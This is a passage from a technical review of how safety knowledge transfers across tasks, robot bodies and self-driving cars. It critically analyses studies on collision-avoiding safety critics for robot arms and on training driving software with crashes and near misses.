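The numbers for the control problem and the quadcopter are typical errors relative to the size of the teacher's action, calculated from the squared errors in the paper. The numbers for the customer records are the share of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

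According to the paper, errors are larger with safe teachers because a small change in the task can require a large change in safe behaviour. Suppose the quadcopter's target is directly behind a forbidden box. If the target moves slightly to the left, the best safe route may go around the left side of the box, and if slightly to the right, around the right side. A pilot that ignores the box only has to adjust its heading a little. A learner that has seen both neighbouring targets may average the two safe routes and fly into the box.

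The paper proves a version of this for the abstract control problem, using the *Lipschitz constant*. This is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task, and functions with a high constant are generally harder to learn from examples. Under certain conditions,

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\,\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

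$K_{\text{safe}}$ and $K_{\text{unsafe}}$ give the best controller for each task with and without the safety requirement. $\|A\|$ measures how strongly the system's state carries over to the next step, $\|B\|$ how strongly the controls affect the state, and $\|R^{-1}\|$ how lightly their use is penalized. The factor $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how nearly these three effects reach their maximum in the same direction.

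With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\|B\| = 0.5$ and $\|R^{-1}\| = 1$, as in one of the paper's experiments, the fraction is about 4.9 for $\|A\| = 0.05$ but 0.7 for $\|A\| = 0.35$. When the fraction is below 1, the proof does not show whether safety makes the problem harder, so it covers only some systems. In the simulated examples, however, the safe constant was consistently the larger of the two. The proof also applies only to disturbances, and the evidence for the forbidden boxes comes from the experiment.

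### How far the results conflict

The errors in the table measure how closely a learner copies its teacher, not how often it fails. A learner that copies a box-avoiding teacher with an error of 12% may still hit fewer boxes than a perfect copy of a teacher that flies straight through them. The paper shows that safe behaviour is harder to copy on new tasks, but it doesn't show that learning from a safe teacher makes a learner less safe on those tasks.

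The quadcopter study also transfers something different from what Srinivasan and colleagues transferred. Its learner has to produce a complete safe flight to an unfamiliar target without any practice, whereas a safety critic only has to estimate whether a given thrust will lead into a box. If the critic assumes the best possible response, its estimate doesn't depend on the target. A learner with a critic would still have to find the new route, but it could practise while the critic blocked thrusts it judged dangerous. I would therefore expect a new target to cause slower learning, blocked actions and lost reward, as happened with the cube, more than extra crashes.

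The diabetes study fits this reading, since safety built into the policies often failed with new patients and a separate filter improved matters. (*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* cites that study as evidence that safety fails to generalise across tasks, although it changed the patients and not the task.)

A critic loses this advantage when the task determines what counts as a failure. For example, one rule for the customer records requires the agent to warn the user before filling in anything if the instruction for a new contact includes neither a phone number nor an email address. Typing a name into the first field can therefore be safe or a violation, depending on the instruction, even though the page looks the same. A critic that receives only the page can't distinguish the two cases. If it also receives the instruction, it has to learn how instructions determine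 violations, and may generalise as badly as the policies did.

The quadcopter would allow a more direct test, which none of these studies ran. Researchers could train a critic on flights to the 30 training targets, including flights that enter the boxes, and then count how often new learners enter a box while they practise reaching the other 10 targets.

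## Does knowledge of danger carry over to different robot bodies?

When only the task changes, a command that drove the arm into a shelf will do so again. On a robot with a different body it may not, because the next state in the critic's equation depends on the robot's link lengths, joints and motors. A failure record from one robot may therefore describe a movement that another robot can make safely, or can't make at all.

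### One hand movement, two elbows

Many robot policies command only the hand, for example "move 20 centimetres back", and leave the joints to each robot's control software. This makes it easy to mix data from different robots, but the commands don't specify how the rest of the arm moves.

Picture two arms from the side. Each has an upper arm and a forearm of equal length $L$, and each holds its hand level with its shoulder, at a distance $d$ in front of it. If the elbow points up, its height above the shoulder is

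$$\sqrt{L^2 - (d/2)^2}.$$

Let $L$ be 40 centimetres for arm A and 50 for arm B, and let both hands start 60 centimetres from the shoulder. A's elbow is then 26 centimetres above the shoulder and B's is 40, so both arms are clear of a shelf that hangs 42 centimetres above the shoulder. Both hands then start to move 20 centimetres straight back toward the shoulder. A's elbow rises to 35 centimetres and never touches the shelf, but B's elbow hits it before the hand has moved 6 centimetres.

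A critic that learned from B's collision would raise a false alarm on A. Transfer from A to B is worse, because the movement ended safely every time in A's records, so the critic would not flag it as dangerous on B.

How a robot can avoid danger also depends on its body. An arm with six joints usually has only a few possible elbow positions for a given hand position and angle, so B may have to move its hand to keep its elbow safe. An arm with seven joints can often swing its elbow sideways without moving its hand.

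### Which knowledge should travel

Both arms could still share the knowledge that the shelf is there and that they shouldn't hit it, but not the joint motion that avoids it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* makes a similar distinction, but separates physical knowledge into rules about space and knowledge about contact. General rules, such as keeping away from people or handling fragile objects carefully, should transfer most easily. Rules about space need new calculations for the new robot's geometry, tools and payload. Knowledge about contact is the most specific to one body, because it depends on how far the gripper gives way, what the touch sensors register and how hard the motors can push.

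*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) explains that without those adjustments, if an engineer replays a recorded hand path on an arm of a different length, the arm may collide with something or be unable to reach the goal. Even a command to move the hand slightly forward can make one robot press harder on an object than another would.

Their survey also suggests that few people are working on this. Three researchers sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the stage at which most of the work remains when someone moves them to a new robot. They put none in the category for safe stopping and recovery, which Domae and colleagues take as a sign of neglect and not of a solved problem. (The sorting was partly a matter of judgement, since all three initially agreed on the stage for only 10 of the 21.)

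### How CrossSafe shares one critic among different arms

CrossSafe, by Tabbara and colleagues, implements this split. It trains one reachability critic and one safe policy, both shared by several two-armed robots, and gives both networks a description of the current robot's body.

The description has one *token*, a list of 256 numbers, for each moving link of the arms and one for each gripper. Part of the description comes from HoloBrain-0, an existing vision-language-action model whose image and robot encoders the researchers left unchanged. They added each link's velocity, its orientation, its place in the chain from shoulder to hand, and its position divided by the arm's reach. A half-extended short arm and a half-extended long arm therefore give the critic similar inputs.

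Each link then needs to take in what is around it. The cameras measure depth, so the system knows where every patch of the image lies in space. The weight that link $i$ gives to patch $j$ is

$$\beta_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left[\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{C}} + f(\log d_{ij}, \hat r_{ij})\right].$$

The first term measures how relevant the patch's content is to the link, using learned lists of $C$ numbers, $q_i$ and $k_j$. The second is a learned function of the distance $d_{ij}$ and direction $\hat r_{ij}$ from the link to the patch. The softmax turns the results into positive weights that add to 1. A box just above an elbow can therefore get a large weight for the elbow and a small one for the hand of the same arm.

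To judge a proposed action, the system calculates from the robot's own design file how far each link would move. The critic gives every link a score $Q_i$ and combines them into a soft version of the minimum,

$$Q = -T \log \sum_i e^{-Q_i/T}, \qquad T = 0.4,$$

so that one endangered link can make the whole action unsafe. If $Q$ is negative, the safe policy takes over and chooses a movement for each joint. Both networks apply the same weights to every link, so they also work on an arm with an extra joint.

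However, the soft minimum depends slightly on the number of links. If all links have the same score, a robot with 16 tokens gets a $Q$ that is $0.4 \times \ln(16/14)$, or about 0.05, lower than a robot with 14. This slightly penalizes the robot with more joints, for no physical reason.

### What happened on the robot left out of training

Tabbara and colleagues tested the system in simulation on five robots and five tasks, such as putting bread in a basket and stacking bowls. They placed a drink carton in the way and used a motion planner that didn't account for it. For each robot and task, they first recorded 20 episodes in which the planner completed the task, sometimes with collisions. They then trained the filter on four of the robots, using these episodes and new ones collected while the robots practised with the filter. They did this five times, leaving out a different robot each time.

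Without the filter, the robots hit the carton in 64.1% of episodes. With it, the rate was 39.8% for the training robots and 49.8% for the robot left out of training. The filter therefore prevented 24.3 collisions per 100 episodes for the training robots and 14.3 for the left-out robot, or about 59% as many.

Filters trained on a single robot reduced the rate to 37.6% on that robot but only to 54.4% on the other four, so only about 37% of the benefit carried over. Training on several bodies seems to help, but the four-robot filters also started with four times as many recorded episodes, and the extra data might account for part of the difference.

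Results vary widely between robots, which the averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, and its last three columns differ in which robots the filter was trained on. Each figure under "one other robot" is an average taken from the detailed results for the single-robot filters.

| Robot | No filter | This robot and three others | The four other robots | One other robot |
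|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 | 45.8 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 59.5 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 63.9 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 34.8 |

The Franka-Panda is the hardest test of the design because it has seven joints per arm, while the other robots have six. The safe policy had to control a joint it had not encountered in training. Collisions still fell from 66.0% to 60.4%, and task success rose from 40.4% to 45.2%. Removing the distance-weighted attention, the added link features or both made this robot collide more often than it did with no filter. But the improvement from the full system is modest, and in two of the five tasks the robot still hit the carton in 96% of episodes. Training on the Franka-Panda itself didn't help much more.

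On the Piper, the transferred filter raised collisions from 51.6% to 56.0% overall and reduced them in only one of the five tasks. A filter trained on the Piper cut them to 29.3%.

The Aloha-AgileX had the lowest collision rate in the table, 13.3%, but it had also almost stopped completing its task. Its success rate fell from 24% without a filter to 2% with a filter that had trained on it and 4% with one that hadn't. Excluding this robot, the average collision rate is about 64% without a filter, 46% with a filter that had trained on the robot being tested, and 51% with one that hadn't. Both the loss in transfer and the benefit of filtering then look smaller. Across all five robots, the average success rate fell from 32.2% without a filter to 23.7% with a filter that had trained on the robot being tested and 29.4% with one that hadn't.

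Like Shithil and Liu's critic, the filter was more lenient in unfamiliar conditions. It intervened in 9.2% of time steps on unfamiliar bodies, compared with 13.2% on familiar ones.

### How far the CrossSafe result reaches

These tests were all in simulation and used one kind of obstacle, a stationary carton that was always near the planned path. The robots left out were new to the filter, but the original training of HoloBrain-0's encoders may have included them. The loss could be larger for a robot that is new to every part of the system. The change in collision rate also ranged from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 35, so the average over five robots is a weak predictor of the result for a sixth.

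Speed is a further obstacle to using the filter on real machines, because a moving arm can't pause for each check the way a simulator can. One full check took 73 milliseconds on the researchers' graphics processor, while the controller issued a command every 40 milliseconds.

A comparison with a different encoder supports the idea that the critic needs information about the robot's body. Tabbara and colleagues built a second filter on X-VLA, another vision-language-action model, which gave the filter the state of the hands but not the positions of the links. On the robot left out of training, collisions fell only to 53.8%, success dropped to 16.7% and the average contact force rose. The two models also differ in other ways, so the missing link positions may not fully explain the result.

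### When experience from other bodies does harm

The Piper and the Aloha-AgileX collided less with a filter trained on data from one other robot than with a filter trained on data from four. Adding bodies to the training data can evidently increase collisions for some robots, and a study of walking robots offers a possible reason.

Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, trained one policy on recordings of 16 simulated robots, most of them with four legs. When the recordings came from expert walkers, the shared policy did as well as policies trained separately for each robot. The researchers then used data in which 70% of the steps came from early, clumsy stages of learning. The four-legged Unitree Go2 scored 52.4 with the shared policy, compared with 13.8 when it learned from its own data alone. But sharing lowered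 the score of the two-legged Unitree G1 from 78.9 to 0.9, and that of the Unitree H1, also two-legged, from 54.5 to 6.0.

Abe and colleagues trace this to conflicting updates. Each robot's data produces an update to the network's weights, and updates in opposing directions partly cancel. When a robot has few similar bodies in the data, the other robots' updates usually outweigh its own. Conflicts became more frequent as the share of poor data and the variety of robots grew. When the researchers grouped the robots by body shape and updated the policy one group at a time, performance rose by up to 39.8%.

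These recordings show clumsy walking and don't mark failures, and the robots learned a whole policy instead of a safety critic. But failure records also consist largely of poor behaviour, so pooling them across very different bodies might cause the same problem. It is unknown whether this happened with the Piper.

### Passing on corrections for the hand

*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) transferred a narrower kind of knowledge, how to correct a hand that is in the wrong place. The researchers took successful runs of a simulated Franka Panda arm and spoiled one stage of each by shifting the hand, turning it or freezing the arm for a while. If the task then failed, the software searched for a hand movement to return the arm to the correct path. It replayed the run with this correction and kept the example only if the task succeeded.

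This produced 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections. The researchers used these pairs and about 56,000 examples without a failure to train a model that processes the camera images every ten steps. If the model detects a developing failure, it moves the hand itself and then returns control to the robot's usual policy.

The researchers tested the same model on an xArm 6, a robot absent from its failure data. Average success over three tasks rose from 85.3% to 92.0%. The arm already succeeded every time at two of the tasks, so the whole gain came from the third, stacking cubes, where success rose from 56% to 76%. If the researchers used 25 runs per task, as in their main tests, that is five more successes. On the original arm, average success with unfamiliar objects (a sphere and a charger) rose from 53.3% to 70.7%.

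A gripper 3 centimetres to the left of a cube has the same problem on either arm, so it makes sense that this knowledge transfers. The xArm 6 also had a usual policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations per task from that robot, and its own software turned each correction into joint movements. Lin and colleagues measured task success, not collisions. In the shelf example, their model's correction could return arm B's hand to the right place, but the elbow would still hit the shelf.

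### Working out the danger afresh for each robot

Two other systems compute what is dangerous from the new robot's own geometry, so they share no failures and have no critic to transfer.

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSteer*, start from policies that learned only from the movements of a gripper, with no arm attached. Without obstacles, these policies succeeded in 90% of attempts on nine different simulated arms, so the skill itself transferred very well. When the researchers added obstacles, success fell to 35.7% and the arms collided in 57.6% of attempts. (The demonstrations contained no obstacles either, so the missing arm is only part of the reason.)

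Like the model in AFIL, these policies refine random numbers into a movement step by step. After each step, EmbodiSteer translates the planned hand path into joint angles for the arm in use and measures the distance $h$ between the whole arm and the nearest obstacle. If $h$ is below a safe distance $d_{\text{safe}}$, the software looks for the change in joint angles $\Delta q$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12 \|J\,\Delta q\|_W^2 + \tfrac12 \lambda \|\Delta q\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot \Delta q \ge \gamma\,(d_{\text{safe}} - h).$$

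The matrix $J$ converts joint movements into hand movements, so the first term measures the disturbance to the hand, and $W$ sets how much each direction matters. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, discourages large joint movements. The condition requires the arm to move away from the obstacle, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly. An arm with seven joints can often meet the condition by swinging its elbow while keeping $J\,\Delta q$ close to zero, which leaves the hand's motion almost undisturbed.

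On the nine simulated arms, this cut collisions from 57.6% to 11.5% and raised success from 35.7% to 64.2%. On two real arms, attempts with a collision fell from 58 to 4 out of 60, and successes rose from 25 to 47. Success rose because collisions had been causing failures. But the method corrects the path only locally and doesn't guarantee safety, and a strong correction can push the robot into situations its policy wasn't trained for.

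*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), first released as *Any-Body Guard*, works directly with joint angles. At each step, its software tests about a thousand nearby arm positions in a virtual copy of the scene. It cuts away the regions where collisions occur and repeats this until the remaining region passes a statistical test. The software shortens any proposed movement that would bring the arm too close to the edge of this safe region. If no region passes the test in time, the arm moves towards the middle of the best one found.

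| Setting | Collisions without X-Safe | Collisions with X-Safe | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Franka Panda | 31.3% of time steps | 0.04% of time steps | 73.3% | 66.4% |
| Real xArm7, new obstacle | 25 of 25 runs | 0 of 25 runs | 52% | 44% |

The main drawback is slower operation. On the real arm, successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54, and the software altered 71% of the movements. Many of these changes were precautionary, since the method slows the arm near obstacles even when the proposed movement is safe.

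The accompanying guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. It is meant to ensure, with 99.5% confidence, that at most 2% of the safe region contains collisions. The paper's formula requires about 2,100 samples per test to reach that confidence, but the listed setting is 1,024, which gives only about 92%. The low collision rates in the experiments don't depend on this calculation.

These results look much better than CrossSafe's, but the tests used different tasks, robots and measures. The geometric methods also need to know where every obstacle is, and X-Safe assumes that obstacles mostly stay still. The methods also need a definition of failure that software can check quickly. Beaudin and colleagues say that no such check exists yet for spilled liquid. Failure records could be most valuable in such cases, because a robot's design file doesn't show how far the robot can tilt a full cup without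 spilling it.

For ordinary collisions, a new robot that can calculate which joint motions are safe seems to gain little from learning them from another robot's failures. It would be more promising to learn what to avoid from shared failures and compute how to avoid it from the robot's own model. CrossSafe partly does this, since it calculates the motion of each link, but it still has to learn the response.

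### What to check again on a new robot

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends new safety checks whenever the robot, its sensors, the type of commands it takes, the training data or the policy changes. For arm B, that would mean measuring clearances for the whole arm, with the tool and load it will carry, and checking that the cameras locate the shelf correctly. If the job involves contact, it would also mean measuring the forces again. After a transfer, a robot can still put objects in exactly the right place while pressing on them too hard, so a high success rate doesn't show that it is safe.

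Alarm thresholds also need to be reset for a new body or camera, because either change can leave a failure detector miscalibrated. Shithil and Liu used 50 failed runs to set their thresholds. A new robot might need some failures of its own to do the same, preferably against soft obstacles or in simulation, and this limits how many failures robots can avoid by sharing experience.

The survey also proposes recording which robots, grippers, sensors, contact conditions and failures a dataset or policy covers. From such a record, the owner of a seven-joint arm could see that all the source agents had six joints. But nobody could have used it to predict the Piper's result, because the Piper has six joints per arm, like three of the four robots that trained its filter. The researchers found the problem only when they ran the filter on the Piper.

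## Training self-driving cars on crashes and near misses

Cars differ much less than robot arms do. Most steer with the front wheels and need similar distances to stop, so an engineer can usually learn something about one car from another car's skid. Useful crash records are harder to find, because few recorded drives end in a crash and most recorded crashes involve human drivers, who often make mistakes that software doesn't. Researchers therefore also train driving software on near misses, on dangerous scenes rebuilt or staged in simulation, and on moments when a person had to take over from the software.

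### How near is a near miss?

A common measure is *time to collision*, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 15 metres behind a lorry that is doing 12. The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second, so

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{15}{20 - 12} \approx 1.9 \text{ seconds}.$$

How dangerous this is depends on how soon the car brakes. If the lorry keeps its speed and the car starts to brake after $t$ seconds, it needs a deceleration of

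$$\frac{(20-12)^2}{2\,(15 - 8t)}.$$

With 1.9 seconds left before a collision, a computer that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs to brake at about 2.4 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. A driver who looks up from a phone after 1.5 seconds needs to brake at 10.7, which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road, and so crashes.

In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue for learning from crashes that almost happened, but warn that nobody agrees on what a time to collision between about 1 and 2.5 seconds means. Many events below 1.5 seconds end safely. The researchers consider such measures reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating how likely a crash was.

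Time to collision also misses some dangers. If one car follows another 3 metres behind at the same speed on a motorway, the time to collision is infinite, although the second car could not avoid a crash if the first braked hard. For paths that cross, researchers often use *post-encroachment time*, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the next arriving there. If a car reaches a crossing 0.8 seconds after a cyclist has cleared it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

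### Why crashes alone teach slowly

Li, Cao and colleagues support their case for near misses with *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely observations can determine an unknown number. Here the unknown number is $p$, the average probability of a crash in one time step, which they put between one in a billion and one in a million. Each step either contains a crash or doesn't, so the information per step is

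$$I(p) = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} \approx \frac{1}{p}.$$

With $N$ independent steps, no unbiased estimate of $p$ can have a variance below $1/(N\,I(p))$, or about $p/N$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the smallest possible error relative to $p$ itself:

$$\text{relative error} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

Since $Np$ is the expected number of crashes, an error of 10% requires 100 crashes, no matter how much uneventful driving the data contain. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and $p$ is one in a billion, a crash happens about every 28,000 hours. Collecting 100 crashes takes 2.8 million hours, or 317 years, of continuous driving.

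The proposed remedy is to also count near misses, which are moments without a crash when a model estimates that the probability of a crash is above some threshold. If near misses occur at a rate $\alpha$, the error drops to about $1/\sqrt{N(p+\alpha)}$. With 1,000 near misses for every crash, 2,800 hours of driving are enough for an error of 10%.

But this error applies to the rate of dangerous events, not the rate of crashes. Those 2,800 hours contain about 100 dangerous events, nearly all of them near misses and most likely none of them crashes, so they provide almost no information about how often danger ends in a crash. To find the crash rate, an engineer also needs to know what share of dangerous events end in crashes, and estimating that share to within 10% still takes about 100 crashes. The formula helps with the crash rate only if the share is already known, perhaps from other roads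 or other drivers.

The calculation also assumes that the time steps are independent, but a hundred steps recorded during ten seconds of tailgating all belong to one event. It needs a model that can already recognise a near miss, so that model's mistakes end up in the data. Li, Cao and colleagues themselves stress that most records leave out the state of the road and the driver's attention. Without these factors, a harmless moment and a deadly one can look the same, so every step carries less information.

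The better reason to use near misses is that a car has to learn what to do, and for this it doesn't need an exact crash rate. A crash shows that a response failed. A near miss shows a response that worked from nearly the same position, which may be just what a learner needs. (In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, policies trained on bad episodes alone did badly.)

If a safety critic learns from labels that record only whether an episode ended in failure, a near miss counts as safe and lowers the estimated risk of the actions that led to it. Engineers can avoid this by using a graded cost, as Chen and Nan do, or by making sure that the data also contain enough similar situations that ended badly.

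### The seesaw problem

Training only on crashes can also make a car worse at what it already does well. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's test facility Mcity, calls this the seesaw problem. Engineers find a fault, run simulated variations of it and train until the fault is gone. Later, another side of the same problem appears, or a new one. For example, a car that has learned to brake hard whenever another car drifts towards its lane might start braking for cars that are only following a bend.

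In a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, Liu's team reported a way to reduce the problem. According to *Self-driving cars*, University of Michigan Engineering's announcement of the study, the researchers trained driving software on crashes and near misses together. In simulated tests, near misses happened a thousand times as often as crashes. Liu points out that in a near miss the vehicle got through a dangerous situation. Training on near misses may reduce the seesaw effect because the car only just handles them, so a correction aimed at crashes is likely to make it fail in those situations first.

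The announcement reports a 90% improvement in safety performance in tests at Mcity but doesn't define the measure, which could be the crash rate or some broader score. A picture caption also gives the figure as "up to 90%", which would make it the best result rather than the typical one. How safe the improved software is also depends on how safe it was before. In separate tests at Mcity, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) estimated that the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe would crash 0.003 times per mile, or about once every 330 miles. Cutting that rate by 90% would still leave about one crash every 3,300 miles.

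At least most of the training events came from simulation. *Self-driving cars*, a summary by the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, the Michigan research centre that helped fund the work, describes a method that generates the valuable situations in simulation and prioritizes them. The caption in the other announcement also mentions real near misses, but not what share of the training events they made up.

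Even the crashes on the test track may have been partly virtual. In an earlier study by many of the same people, *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) drove a real car around Mcity and another track while augmented reality supplied the traffic. If the 2026 test worked the same way, a real car hit or missed virtual vehicles. Feng and colleagues also removed uneventful moments from the data to focus on dangerous ones, which made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient. The announcement's other large number, a 99.9% reduction in test miles, refers to this kind of gain and doesn't mean that cars became safer.

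*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) takes the preference for near misses further. In its simulation, a self-driving car and a hostile vehicle take turns training. The hostile vehicle has to create a near miss, rather than a collision as is usual in such training, so the car can always find a way to avoid a crash. The idea comes from research on human learning, in which a slightly more capable partner can be the best teacher.

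### When every recorded danger ends well

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from near misses if its training data contains no crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) studies this problem in world models that generate video. These models take the current camera image and a possible path for the car, and generate what the camera would see over the next few seconds. A car could use such a model to compare paths before choosing one.

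The usual training videos come from drives in which the driver or a safety operator resolved nearly every conflict. When a pedestrian steps out, the car stops in time. A model trained on these videos learns that dangerous situations end well. The paper calls this survivorship bias because nearly all the dangerous situations in the videos are ones that people survived unharmed.

To measure the bias, the researchers took 100 dashcam scenes in which the recording car was about to crash. They started the prediction about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact and gave each model the camera image and the car's recorded path, but not anyone else's movements. People who didn't know which model had generated each video then noted whether it showed a collision.

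Starting half a second before impact, the existing models Vista and GEM produced a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes, respectively. In the rest, the danger usually went away for no good reason. Most often the generated car left the path it had been given, for example by stopping early. In other videos, the gap between the vehicles stopped shrinking or the whole scene froze. In one Vista video, a van crossing the road vanished.

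The researchers then built what they call a neutral world model by further training a general video generator on 7,700 clips of ordinary driving and 7,939 clips from dashcam accident videos. Of the clips from accident videos, 6,194 showed a crash and 1,745 showed a harmless stretch from earlier in the video. Because turns were rare, the researchers repeated the turning clips five times. With these repeats included, crashes made up 41% of the training examples.

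They also changed what counts as a large error. A pedestrian may fill only a small part of the image, so a model can reproduce the road and buildings almost perfectly and still get the pedestrian wrong. The training procedure multiplies the error at each point of the image by

$$W = 1 + \bar A,$$

where $\bar A$ is larger in areas that contain other road users and close to zero elsewhere. The model still has to get the background right, but mistakes about people and vehicles cost more.

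Half a second before impact, the neutral model produced a collision in 86% of the 100 scenes. It also produced collisions in 8% of 50 harmless clips from the same accident videos, compared with 2% each for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips from the ordinary driving data, no model exceeded 1%. The harmless dashcam clips are the important check because a model that had only learned to associate dashcam footage with crashes would have produced collisions in them too. But with only 50 clips, the model's actual rate of false collisions could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

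Even a low rate of false predictions would cause trouble if a car braked at every predicted collision. If one clip in 10,000 led to a crash, and the model falsely predicted collisions in 1% of ordinary driving clips, then with the rates above it would raise about 100 false alarms for each crash it caught. The researchers instead use the model to compare possible paths, so a false prediction does harm only if it makes the car choose a worse path.

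The gap between 86% and 12% probably overstates the effect of the accident videos. The test scenes came from the same collection as the neutral model's training clips, though from different videos, and the models differ in other ways too. The recorded path may also have revealed the crash. The model receives the car's position at four later moments, the first about 0.8 seconds ahead, so when the prediction starts half a second before impact, all four positions come from after the crash. A sudden stop or sideways slide strongly suggests a crash, and only the neutral model had learned what such paths look like in accident footage.

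### Choosing between two paths

Two further tests avoid this problem, because the paths don't come from crashes. The first used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The researchers selected 200 scenes in which two driving policies proposed different paths and only one was good. A world model generated a video for each path, and a fixed formula scored the videos for safety, progress and comfort. The car took the path with the higher score.

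On NAVSIM's scale from 0 to 1, the chosen paths averaged 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959. The bad path in each scene scored below 0.2, so always following the same policy would have scored between about 0.48 and 0.58. These scores imply that the neutral model picked the right path in roughly four out of five scenes and Vista in about three out of five. But scenes where only one policy fails badly are unusual, so the gain in everyday driving would be much smaller.

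For the second test, a safety operator drove a van at walking to jogging speed along a test route in Wisconsin while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the van's path. The researchers ran six trials, some with snow and some without, and in some the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial they picked five moments before the dummy started to cross and five during the crossing. At each moment, the models had to choose between driving on and braking, and the researchers counted the operator's choice as correct.

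| Model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral model | 90% | 100% |

The neutral model's three mistakes all came at the last moment before the dummy moved, when the model would have braked slightly too early. Vista would have driven on towards the dummy in 21 of 30 cases. Neither model had trained on data from this van, so the knowledge from other drivers' accidents carried over to a new vehicle and camera.

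A person drove the van throughout the trials and the models only judged selected images afterwards, so the trials don't show that the van would have driven safely by itself. The 60 decisions also come from just six runs with one dummy. The neutral model needs 23 seconds to generate about four seconds of video, so it can't yet help a moving car, but it could already label recorded situations or check another system's decisions after a drive.

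### Staging failures for another driver

Dashcam videos show what follows a mistake but not what the driver should have done. Qu, Huang and colleagues provide both in *SAFER* (2026), a driving system unrelated to Slack and colleagues' grasping system of the same name. It uses half-trained driving agents and deliberate disturbances to cause failures in a simulator, and lets the failures run to the end. An expert agent that can read the simulator's exact state labels every step with the action it would have taken and the value it expects. A world model trains on these records before its planner starts to drive, then continues to train on the planner's own driving.

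In the driving simulator CARLA, the car completed 95% of the route distance on average, the best result among the methods compared. In another simulator, its average reward was also the highest, at 53.4 in regular traffic and 49.0 in dangerous traffic. In CARLA, the system received an exact view of the road from above, which is much easier to work with than camera images.

Qu, Huang and colleagues train the collision estimate so that harder braking never raises the predicted risk. This prevents some absurd predictions, but it could also make the estimate miss the risk of being hit from behind when a car brakes hard in dense traffic.

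### Rebuilding rare events from ordinary logs

Staged failures are limited to what someone thinks to stage. *World Engine* (2026) instead starts from real traffic and applies *post-training*, the further training of a policy that can already drive. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the aim at this stage shifts from closely matching recordings to driving well when the car's own actions affect what happens next.

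World Engine first trains a policy to imitate human driving. It then replays recorded traffic in a simple simulator, with the policy in control of the car, and keeps every scene in which the policy hits something or leaves the road. The human driver may have handled the same scene without trouble. So the failure is the policy's own and happens only in simulation, in a situation recorded from other people's driving. Some of these failures will be false because the recorded cars can't react to the policy. For example, if the policy drives more slowly than the human did, a recorded car behind may run into it.

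Next, the software rebuilds each scene in three dimensions from the camera and laser data, so it can generate the view from positions where the original car never was. A second model generates new behaviour for the surrounding traffic. It can make a neighbouring car cut in sooner or hesitate, turning one recorded scene into hundreds of variations. The policy then practises in these variations with reinforcement learning, and training prioritises moments of failure or near failure. To prevent the seesaw effect, World Engine mixes in ordinary driving and penalises the policy for moving too far from its original behaviour.

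The researchers compared several kinds of further training on nuPlan, a public driving dataset. All figures come from simulated drives through rare, dangerous scenes, and higher is better in every column.

| Further training on | Success rate | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recordings of common scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
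| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Simulated practice without generated traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full World Engine | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full method cut the share of failed scenes from 26% to 11%. Training on recordings of the same rare scenes didn't raise the success rate, although it considerably improved the planned paths' offline scores. A fixed recording can't show the policy what its own actions lead to, so the policy has to practise in the scene.

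The row for synthetic replays shows that success rate alone can be misleading. With this training, the car succeeded almost as often as with the full method, but it made about 30% less progress than before any further training. The full method also led to less progress than practice without generated traffic, so part of its extra safety probably comes from more cautious driving.

The paper estimates that imitation alone would need about ten times as much driving data to match these gains. This figure comes from extending a trend line, not from an experiment.

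### What happened in a production system

The team also applied World Engine to Huawei's driving system, which is installed in more than a million vehicles. The starting policy had learned from over 80,000 hours of real driving. Huawei's test system then ran the software on the car's computer and fed it simulated sensor data.

| Simulated test | Event | Change after World Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Rare interactions (1,206 cases) | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
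| Rare interactions (1,206 cases) | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| Rare cut-ins (643 cases) | Collisions | −45.5% |
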